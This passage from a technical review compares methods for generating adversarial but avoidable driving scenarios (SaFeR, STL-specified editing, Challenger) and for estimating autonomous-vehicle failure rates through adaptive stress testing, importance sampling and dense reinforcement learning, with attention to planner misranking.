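V(s) = min over ego policies of max over time of h,

where s is the current state of the two vehicles. The function h equals −1 while they are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 once they are closer. If V is zero or less, some way of driving keeps them apart. SaFeR rejects tokens that make V positive. When every allowed token does so, it picks the one with the lowest V.

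Computing V exactly would require trying every possible ego policy, so a network estimates it from 300,000 simulated interactions. Removing the check raised the collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7%, but the share of scenes that a reactive planner survived fell from 86.5% to 52.7%.

Cui and colleagues compared SaFeR with four earlier methods on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They first replayed the human's recorded drive to count collisions, then let Diffusion Planner drive and measured the share of scenes it survived, which they call the solution rate.

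| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

On 1,000 nuPlan scenes, SaFeR again had the highest solution rate (80.1%) and the lowest divergences, and its collision rate was 75.7%. ADV-BMT caused more collisions than SaFeR on both datasets.

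The realism figures are good evidence for SaFeR, but the solution rate is a doubtful measure of whether collisions are avoidable. Cui and colleagues conclude from ADV-BMT's rate of 32.4% that most of its collisions were unavoidable, but Diffusion Planner may have failed to avoid collisions that it could have avoided. Easy scenes also raise the rate. Testers want scenes where the planner has a crash it could have avoided, and with Diffusion Planner these can make up at most 13.5% of SaFeR's Waymo set. Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions used to train the feasibility network, which may have favoured SaFeR in this comparison.

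### Specifying the attack and the response

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues make avoidability part of the scenario's definition. They first tried ordinary guidance inside a diffusion model, but the next denoising step moved the adversary back towards normal driving. They now let the model finish generating an ordinary scene, and then they edit it.

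A language model turns a description such as "the lead vehicle brakes hard" into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One condition for this scenario is

F[0.8, 2] G[0, 1] (acceleration < −3.5 m/s²).

F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". The lead vehicle must therefore start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene and keep it up for a second. The logic also gives a margin, which is +0.5 for steady braking at 4 m/s² and −0.5 at 3 m/s². The solver can follow the gradient of this margin, and the margin's sign shows whether the finished scene meets the condition.

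Each condition names the road user it may change. A checking program rejects drafts that break the rules, for example by letting the ego vehicle respond before the attack is visible, and returns the errors to the language model for up to three rounds of repair. The solver then works in stages:

1. It makes a small change to the adversary's trajectory that satisfies the attack conditions, assuming that the ego vehicle doesn't react.
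2. It finds the moment at which the attack becomes visible.
3. It keeps the ego vehicle on its original trajectory until 0.6 seconds after that moment.
4. It then looks for a small change to the rest of the ego vehicle's trajectory that avoids the adversary.

A final check accepts the scene only if every condition holds. The method has no counterpart to λ because it treats the attack as a requirement and the solver keeps the edit small.

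With the roles separated, 71% of attempts gave a valid scenario. When Zeng and colleagues let every condition move both vehicles, the share fell to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to move the adversary away. A hand-weighted objective, tuned separately for each scenario type, gave valid scenarios in 57% of attempts. The published guidance of CTG++, the diffusion model that supplied the nuScenes scenes, gave valid scenarios in 1 of 100 cut-in cases and 27 of 100 braking cases.

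The contribution of the language model is less certain. Specifications from six language models led to valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts, compared with 100 of 698 when the same models wrote program code for the objective. In the comparison Zeng and colleagues had fixed in advance, specifications had an advantage of 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14.

#### How the study judges avoidability

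A scenario counts as avoidable if the ego vehicle can keep its original trajectory until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible, then stay on the road and avoid colliding with other road users. Collisions in which the ego vehicle is hit from behind are excluded. The vehicle must also stay within physical limits, including a maximum deceleration of 4.5 m/s².

The solver uses the adversary's future trajectory to compute the ego vehicle's response, as STRIVE's solution search does. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check that does not use this information. They held the adversary's trajectory fixed and made the ego vehicle brake in its lane after the delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main comparison, and none required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². The result means that many of the scenarios were easy, but it is much stronger evidence of avoidability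 than SaFeR's solution rate because it does not depend on foresight or a particular planner.

#### How often planners failed

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in closed loop on 100 edited, avoidable scenarios from each of two collections of recordings, and on the original scenes. They counted an at-fault collision or a departure from the drivable area as a failure.

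| Recordings | Planner | Original scenes | Generated scenes | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 |

The increases are calculated from unrounded rates. Nearly all the added failures were collisions with the adversary, and no failure in the original scenes involved that vehicle, so the attack is very likely the cause. The starting rates on CommonRoad are low partly because the original ego trajectories there were Diffusion Planner's own plans, and the researchers had dropped every scene in which such a plan failed.

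#### Making the ego vehicle brake harder

The size of the increase depends heavily on scenario difficulty. Zeng and colleagues kept the ego vehicle's braking limit at 4.5 m/s² and varied how much braking the attack demanded. In the harder versions, the lead vehicle brakes to a standstill, and by the time the ego vehicle is allowed to react, it must decelerate at more than *a* to stop behind the lead vehicle. They ran each version on the same 100 nuScenes braking cases.

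| Demand *a* | Valid scenarios | Median deceleration needed | Scenarios needing at least 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 0.50 m/s² | 1 |
| 2 m/s² | 72 | 1.50 m/s² | 24 |
| 3 m/s² | 68 | 1.75 m/s² | 32 |
| 4 m/s² | 64 | 2.00 m/s² | 33 |

The measured deceleration is lower than *a* because it only has to prevent contact within the five-second scene, whereas *a* is the deceleration for stopping with a gap to spare.

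On the 64 cases that remained valid at *a* = 4, Flow Planner failed in 42%, up from 13% in the default version of the same cases. Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose only from 8% to 11%. On CommonRoad, Flow Planner's rate rose from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%. The increase of 5 to 15 points is therefore specific to the default difficulty and is not a general measure of how fragile these planners are.

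The braking limit also affects which scenarios count as avoidable, although the study does not vary it. The hardest scenario at *a* = 4 required braking at 4.0 m/s². On a wet road that allowed only 3 m/s², braking could not prevent the crash, so a planner's crash there would no longer be evidence of a fault.

None of these results measures misranking, because neither planner chooses from a scored set of candidates. The scenarios would still suit a test for misranking well. Moderate braking in the lane is enough to avoid the collision, and a planner like DriveIRL always generates braking candidates. If it crashed in one of these scenes, its candidate set would very probably have contained a safe option. The tester would then only need to find out whether the scorer misranked the candidates or was given wrong information about the scene.

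### From trajectories to camera images

The generators described so far produce vehicle positions, but many planners need camera images. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns adversarial traffic into video from six cameras.

One generator uses a diffusion model to produce a batch of trajectories for one vehicle in a recorded nuScenes scene. A simulator drives each trajectory with a simple vehicle model, and a formula scores the result, penalising collisions and leaving the road and rewarding closeness to the ego vehicle. Higher-scoring trajectories are more likely to advance to the next round, where the program creates variations by adding some noise and having the diffusion model remove it. After five rounds, the best trajectory becomes the adversary's plan. Once the whole scene is complete, a second diffusion model renders it. A typical scene takes about 14 minutes, nearly half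 of it for rendering.

Xu and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a trajectory, on 156 generated scenes. Rendering alone could confuse a planner, so they also rendered the original scenes without an adversary. The figures are the shares of three-second plans that would hit something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Original video | Rendered, no adversary | Rendered, adversary |
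|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Adding an adversary to the rendered scenes raised the collision rate about sevenfold for SparseDrive and nineteenfold for VAD. Rendering alone had little effect. The absolute rates are low partly because each scene contributes many moments, including some before the adversary is close. All these results are open loop.

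When one planner failed in a scene, the others often failed in it too. The researchers had filtered the scenes for difficulty, so some overlap is expected, but it still suggests that the planners share weaknesses.

Xu and colleagues reviewed some of the failures by hand. In one, UniAD predicted that a car on its right would turn right, but the car was overtaking. In others, a planner predicted the adversary's movement reasonably well but still produced an unsafe plan. To find misranking in a planner with a scorer, one would look at this second kind of failure. DiffusionDrive scores its candidates, but the study reports only its collisions.

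Challenger keeps a scene only if the human driver's recorded trajectory would still be safe in it. This guarantees that a safe trajectory exists but, like AdvSim's rule, excludes cut-ins that force the ego vehicle to brake.

### Comparing the generators

The studies use different planners, recordings and definitions of a crash, so their numbers do not form a ranking.

| Source | Criticality | Realism | Avoidability | Diversity |
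|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | At-fault collisions up from 4% to 23–26% | Speeds, accelerations and jerk about as close to normal driving as SAFE-SIM's | No separate test | One type of attack measured, on 25 scenes |
| Li and colleagues | Any two vehicles collide in 39–46% of scenes | Best score in most settings | No test | No measure |
| Cui and colleagues | 76% of replayed drives collide | Lowest divergence of five methods | One planner survives 80–87% | No measure |
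| Zeng and colleagues | Planner failures up by 5–15 points | Adversary accelerates less like recorded traffic than before editing | Simple braking avoids all 284 | 11 of 16 crash types |
| Xu and colleagues | 1–7% of plans collide | Rendered video close to the original in quality | Recorded drive stays safe | Examples only |

The criticality figures measure different things. A collision with a replayed drive shows only that the adversary got in the way of a driver who could not react. A failure by a reactive planner is stronger evidence of a fault in the planner, provided that the scene was avoidable. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) also reports how often the time to collision falls below thresholds of one to three seconds. This measure captures close encounters but does not show whether the planner handled them well.

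Most of the realism measures compare overall distributions of speed and acceleration, so they can miss gentle but implausible manoeuvres, as AdvSim's limits did. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method's realism depends on physical limits and small edits rather than on the diffusion model, because they edit the scene after the model has finished. On nuScenes, editing increased the distance between their adversaries' accelerations and recorded ones from 0.47 to 0.89 m/s².

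Scenario diversity receives the least attention. Zeng and colleagues tried 16 types of crash from a list by the US road safety agency NHTSA and produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of them. For four of those 11, only one attempt was valid, and all 24 attempts at straight crossing paths at a junction without signals failed. Starting from ten generated versions of each recorded scene, rather than a single version, raised the average number of distinct valid scenarios from 0.51 to 2.35. Two scenarios counted as distinct if the adversaries' paths differed by at least a metre.

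Avoidability matters most for finding misrankings. Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence of it, while SaFeR provides better evidence of realistic motion.

### What safe traffic leaves out

Guidance multiplies the model's probability by another factor, so a behaviour with probability zero never appears, however large λ is. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but their estimates for rare behaviour are unreliable, and STRIVE's prior has the same problem.

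Suppose the swerve in the first example has a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally dangerous case, a car running a red light, has a probability of one in a trillion because it never appears in the recordings. The two have the same energy, so λ changes both probabilities by the same factor. The generator will therefore produce ten million swerves for every car that runs the light, however strong the guidance is, even if that ratio is wrong.

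Many crashes also begin with a driver who fails to react. A distracted driver may hold an ordinary speed while the traffic ahead stops. A generator trained on attentive drivers, who slow down in this situation, assigns a low probability to the dangerous behaviour, even though holding a steady speed is common in general. The driving world models described earlier left out crashes for much the same reason.

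SaFeR excludes everything beyond its 20 most likely tokens, which could rule out an atypical driver. But because each token is short, likely tokens can still combine into a manoeuvre that is rare as a whole. Cui and colleagues show examples in which a car refuses to yield at a junction and a parked car, which STRIVE had difficulty with, pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. These examples show that a generator can sometimes produce atypical driving, but not how often.

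Training data also limits Challenger when it renders the video. The renderer was trained only on scenes without collisions and cannot produce a realistic crash, which is one reason Challenger's search penalises contact between vehicles. In the study by Pal and colleagues, the planner and adversary were both trained on nuPlan. A behaviour missing from those recordings would be unfamiliar to the planner and unlikely to come from the adversary, so the test would tend to miss the situations for which the planner is least prepared.

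Starting from crash statistics avoids part of this problem. Zeng and colleagues take their scenario types from NHTSA's list, so an attack doesn't have to be common in the recordings, although the surrounding scene still does. The list has 23 types that involve another road user and suit this kind of simulation. The team could not generate seven of them because the available scenes lacked necessary elements such as traffic-signal states, reversing vehicles or parked adversaries.

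## Finding the likeliest failures and estimating how often they occur

The generators described so far make dangerous traffic common in a test, but their output does not show how common it would be on the road. With a probability model of traffic, a tester can search for the failure that is most likely under that model and estimate how often failures of all kinds would occur. The studies below count collisions or close encounters, but do not check how a scorer ranked its candidate trajectories.

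### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing divides a simulated drive into short time steps. At each step, a search program picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it, and the vehicle under test responds. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as finding the disturbances x₀, x₁ and so on that maximise

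p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure.

Here p(x | s) is the traffic model's probability of disturbance x in state s.

The program finds these disturbances by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each ordinary step it receives log p(x | s). At the end of the run it receives a fixed bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the vehicles if there wasn't. The logs add up to the log of the whole sequence's probability, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure.

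Suppose a neighbouring car acts ten times, and one swerve or three drifts towards the ego vehicle will cause a collision. Each time, the car keeps its course with probability 0.98, drifts with probability 0.019 or swerves with probability 0.001. The reward follows later versions of the method, which give no bonus for a failure but apply a large penalty if the run ends without one. In this example the penalty is 10,000.

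| Sequence, with fixed timing | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its course throughout | 0.82 | −10,000.2 |
| Three drifts | 0.000006 | −12.0 |
| One swerve | 0.0008 | −7.1 |

The search settles on the swerve. A search that only minimised distance would have no reason to prefer it to the drifts.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three crews received the same climb instruction and gained no vertical separation, a fault the developers already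 knew about.

Other failures occurred only when a pilot suddenly accelerated towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than their model implied, partly because the model left out the early warnings that pilots receive.

### The pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to driving. A simulated car approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour while the search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The car followed a rule-based driver model that adjusts its speed to whatever is ahead, so it did not rank candidate trajectories.

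They compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and spends more time on promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

| Starting situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
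| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The tree-search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for unreliable runs. Without that factor, deep learning's advantage shrinks to about sixfold in the first situation and sixteenfold in the third, and tree search is much faster in the second. The tree-search count also stops at the first collision, so it leaves out any further search for a more likely one.

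Of the three collisions, only the one in the second situation exposed a fault an engineer could fix. The car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it very little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest making it monitor the area beyond the kerb.

The study's measure of likelihood is also a problem. Each step's reward was −log(1 + M) instead of log-probability, where M is the disturbance's distance from its expected value, roughly in standard deviations. Under the study's bell-shaped model of disturbances, log-probability falls by M²/2, so ten disturbances with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total, while a single one with M = 10 lowers it by 50. The substitute reward reverses the order, giving a penalty of 6.9 for the ten small disturbances and 2.4 for the large one. A search that uses it can select one abrupt movement over a gradual approach that is far more probable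 under the model.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The search's tendency to find useless failures was clearer in a larger test. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and used the search to find 25 failures, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

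The original reward does not discourage this. A pedestrian can reach a stationary car with small, probable movements, and the reward does not depend on who caused the contact. It is also as high for a slight variation on a known failure as for a new kind of failure.

Corso and colleagues tried two remedies in separate experiments. One added a bonus for failures whose paths lay far from those already found.

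| Kind of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails to avoid a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian walks into or up to a car | 25 | 15 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the cars' driving, although most still did not.

Under the other remedy, a collision counted only if the ego vehicle had broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for a large enough share of the run. These rules define a minimum safe distance and how each party must respond when the distance is too short. Most collisions found with the original reward involved no improper driving by the ego vehicle, but every collision recorded with the new reward involved some, and in most of those the vehicle drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors made the ego vehicle drive straight into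 a pedestrian without stopping.

The result depends on the rules' settings. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car responds instantly. With their other settings, a car at 40 km/h must then keep about 9 metres from a pedestrian standing in its path. A reaction time of one second would raise that to about 22 metres, and the car would count as at fault in many more collisions. The rules also assess the car's conduct, whereas STRIVE's solution test looks for a trajectory that would have avoided the crash.

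#### Searching without a probability model

Sometimes nobody has a usable probability for each disturbance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaced the probability with a classifier trained on moments that people had labelled dangerous or safe. In one of two motorway set-ups, the median share of time steps that broke the safety rules was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided by following distance. The failures this search finds may be more instructive, but they are no longer the likeliest ones.

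The driving network in this study gave each of five actions a value, and the car took the action with the highest, so the network is similar to a scorer. Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried steering the search towards moments when the best action's value was well above the average, but this barely changed the results. Such a search uses the network's own values to identify when the choice of action matters, so it would tend to miss a scene where the network wrongly rates braking and driving on as equally good.

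### Comparing two systems, or two scorers

Lee and colleagues also built a differential version, which looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side with the same random seeds. Apart from the probability terms, the reward is

(bonus if system 1 fails, otherwise −d₁) − (bonus if system 2 fails, otherwise −d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the closest distances in the two runs. The search therefore pushes the first system towards a failure and the second away from one.

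Researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. From 2,700 starting situations, the search returned 27,000 paths, including 28 in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 cases in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, where it reduced the risk by 17% to 54%. But the two counts don't measure relative risk, because the search was looking for these failures and found many of them from the same few starting points.

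An engineer could use the method to compare two scorers, such as the versions before and after retraining. Both simulators would use the same perception network and candidate generator, so only the scorer would differ. Until the two scorers first disagree, both vehicles face the same scene and have the same candidate trajectories. If scorer A's choice then leads to a crash and scorer B's does not, that is good evidence that the candidates included a safer one, which largely rules out an unavoidable crash or a gap in the generator. The engineer would still need to simulate both choices from that moment, because a later decision might have caused the crash.

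Once the two vehicles behave differently, the same seed can produce different traffic disturbances, so B may avoid a failure only because another car behaved better in its simulation. Specifying each road user's accelerations directly would prevent this, but cars that react to the ego vehicle would then need separate treatment.

The comparison also misses errors that the two scorers share. If both learned from the same uneventful driving, both may undervalue braking in a cut-in, and the search would discard that scene because both vehicles crash.

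### From one failure to a failure rate

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) that no single failure can be more probable than the likeliest one, so its probability is an upper limit for each of the others. This limit is valid only if the search has found the likeliest failure, and they acknowledge that the search can settle on a less likely one. Even a correct limit is a poor guide to the total probability of failure. If the likeliest failure has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million, failures as a whole occur about once in 10,000 runs.

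The direct way to estimate the total is to simulate ordinary traffic N times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the typical relative error as

√((1 − p) / (N × p)).

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

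Importance sampling draws scenarios from a sampler that produces failures more often than ordinary traffic does, then weights each failure to recover the rate in ordinary traffic. If a scenario x has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) under the sampler, a failure in that scenario has weight P(x)/q(x). The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of scenarios sampled.

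Suppose the sampler makes 10% of runs fail and every failure has the same weight. The weight must be 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error is then √(0.9 / (N × 0.1)), which falls to 10% at N = 900.

| | Ordinary traffic | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run fails | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Runs needed for a 10% error | 100 million | 900 |
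| Failures expected in those runs | 100 | 90 |

In practice, the weights vary, which increases the number of runs needed. If one sampled failure in every 100 had 100 times the weight of each of the others, the tester would need about 25,000 runs for the same precision.

#### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Now suppose that cut-ins cause 0.4 failures per million runs and cars running a red light cause the other 0.6, which together give the one-in-a-million rate. A tester who has thought only of cut-ins builds a sampler that never produces a car running a red light. With this sampler, 10% of runs fail, each with a weight of 0.000004.

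After 900 runs, the tester has about 90 failures and estimates a rate of 0.4 per million, with a measured error of 10%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.48, but the true rate is 1.0 per million. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because the measured error comes from the variation among the failures the sampler produced.

The estimate is correct when averaged over many repeated tests, as long as q(x) is above zero for every possible failure, but a single test can still be far off. Suppose the sampler produces a red-light failure once in ten million runs. Each such failure must then have a weight of 6. The chance of seeing one in 900 runs is about 1 in 11,000, so nearly every tester would still report 0.4 per million. The rare tester who did see one would report nearly 7,000 times the true rate.

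Always including some ordinary traffic in the samples prevents enormous importance weights, but the failures that the sampler misses remain rare in those samples. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses samplers with several components, which can in principle concentrate on several kinds of failure at once. The search still has to discover a kind of failure before a component can concentrate on it, and unseen kinds of event remain a problem for any claim of coverage.

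### The ideal sampler

The best possible sampler produces only failures, each as often as it would occur among real failures:

f(τ) = P(τ) / P(failure) if the run τ ends in a failure, and 0 otherwise.

This is the distribution over failures. Under it, every weight equals P(failure), so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But the distribution's formula includes that rate, which the tester doesn't yet know.

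Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, show how to build this sampler one step at a time. Let v(s) be the probability of an eventual failure from state s. If a disturbance x leads from s to s′, the ideal sampler picks it with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s).

Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in with probability 1%, after which the chance of a crash is 20%. Otherwise it stays in its lane, and the chance of a crash is 0.1%. Then v(s) is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00299. The ideal sampler makes the car cut in 67% of the time and stay in its lane 33% of the time. These are the proportions of crashes that happen each way, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the single most probable path to a crash.

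To prove this, we multiply the probabilities along a run. Every intermediate v cancels, leaving the run's ordinary probability multiplied by the final v and divided by the initial v. The final v is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the initial v is the overall failure probability, so the product is f.

Corso and colleagues estimated v by working backwards from collisions in a simulation of the ego vehicle turning left across traffic. With one other car, they divided positions and speeds into 15 levels each. With four other cars there were too many combinations, so they solved each pairing separately and trained a network to combine the answers.

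| Method | Runs that fail, one other car | Runs that fail, four other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Estimated distribution over failures | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The failures were also far more probable than those found by making all disturbances equally likely. In one, a car signalled a turn but went straight, and the ego vehicle pulled out in front of it.

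These results show that the method finds collisions efficiently, but Corso and colleagues left estimating a failure rate for later work. They chose the disturbance probabilities by hand, and in the larger test only one car could deviate at each step, which excludes crashes that require two drivers to act unusually at the same moment. The ego vehicle followed fixed rules, so the experiment did not test a learned ranking of trajectories.

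### Rare-event simulation on a motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete driving systems that worked from simulated sensor data. The ego vehicle shared a two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other vehicles. Networks trained on recorded traffic controlled the other five, and the sampler could change their starting positions, speeds and driving style.

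The sampler learned by the cross-entropy method. The program repeatedly samples a batch of scenarios, selects the few most dangerous, and shifts the sampler towards them, using weights to account for how probable each scenario ordinarily is. In the finished sampler's scenarios, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. They checked the estimates for one driving system against 1.3 million ordinary simulations. The figures are dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

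| Time to collision below | Ordinary, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Three of the four estimates are below the benchmark, and the gap at 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 times its standard error. For a second system, which drives from camera images, all four estimates are a third to a half or more below those from the same number of ordinary runs. The estimates within each test share their runs, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate comparisons. Still, one would expect this pattern if the sampler undersamples some kinds of danger.

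O'Kelly and colleagues report that their sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. This comparison excludes the runs needed to learn the sampler, which numbered 500,000 for the first system, five times as many as the estimate used, and 20,000 for the camera-based system. They also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on real roads, but much of this comes from a simulator that runs faster than real time.

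### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by changing very little of the traffic. All vehicles behave normally except at selected moments, when one may make an adversarial manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network. Because few actions differ from ordinary traffic, the weights stay manageable even on long drives.

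Training such a network is hard because almost every moment of driving is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from these moments. Feng and colleagues remove them from the training data and join the remaining ones, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

The network's reward is based on the variance of the crash-rate estimate, so training favours precise estimates over large numbers of crashes. Feng and colleagues also encountered the missed-failure problem when the network learned from scenarios it had generated itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy that explored more widely.

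| Simulated environment | Ordinary tests needed | Tests needed with dense learning | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

All these figures are for a margin of 30% either side of the estimate, which is looser than in the worked example. They exclude the work of training the traffic, but the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model, with a gain of about 1,000 times. Feng and colleagues report gains of around 100,000 times on physical test tracks with simulated traffic. Checking that would take 20 million or more ordinary track tests, which is too many to run.

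The most thorough check was on the 400-metre motorway, where Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary simulations. The estimated and simulated crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the breakdowns by crash type and severity. But at the measured rate of 0.158 crashes per million runs, the ordinary simulations contained only about 37 crashes, which gives the benchmark a standard error of about 16%. The comparison would have detected an estimate that missed most crashes, but probably not one that missed a fifth of them.

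The accelerated test produced about 10,000 crashes, so its statistical error was much smaller. But its weights varied considerably, which increased the number of tests needed. If the weights had been equal, about 9,300 tests would have been enough at the crash frequency in the accelerated traffic, instead of 91,000.

This design allows every manoeuvre that is possible in ordinary traffic, which satisfies the condition for an estimate that is correct on average. However, it selects the adversary and its manoeuvre using a formula for how critical each situation is. A crash caused by a vehicle that the formula overlooks would happen no more often than in ordinary traffic, so a short test would probably miss it.

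### Later work and the traffic model

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of crash-rate test with an examination on known situations, like a driving test. Both tests treat the vehicle as a black box, so an outside body could run them without the manufacturer's code. *Part II* (2026) applies the framework to an open-source driving system.

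The examination grades each case by the braking it requires. A cut-in counts as medium risk, for example, if the required deceleration falls between the 1st and 10th percentiles of recorded cut-ins. Each case runs three times, and one collision means failure. This catches consistent faults but often misses intermittent ones. A vehicle that crashes in 10% of attempts would pass all three runs 73% of the time.

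Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing only extreme cases is a mistake. If a vehicle often fails in routine traffic, an importance sampler that concentrates on aggressive drivers will oversample the failures those drivers cause and undersample the routine ones.

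Even a perfect sampler estimates only the crash rate in the modelled traffic, which can differ greatly from the real rate. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) tested a model in which human drivers' accelerations vary according to a bell curve. The simulated drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, whereas the real rate of about two crashes per million miles would have produced around 70. A bell curve makes large deviations extremely rare, so the study proposes a power law, which makes them more common. Importance sampling would have reached the same near-zero crash rate with less computing, without revealing the error in the model.

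### Estimating the rate of misranking

The same weights can estimate how often misranking causes a crash. In the worked example, the tester has 90 failed runs out of 900 and enough compute to simulate every candidate in each failed run. If misranking caused 30 of the crashes, the estimated rate of such crashes is 30 × 0.00001 / 900, or about one in three million runs. The relative error is about 18%, larger than for crashes as a whole because the estimate is based on fewer events.

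Finding misrankings that end without a crash requires a different sampler, because one trained to produce collisions isn't trained to generate those scenes. A tester could instead train the sampler on the cost margin between safe and dangerous candidates, but simulating many candidates in every run could offset much of the saving in computation.

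## Retraining scorers on the failures found, and filtering their choices

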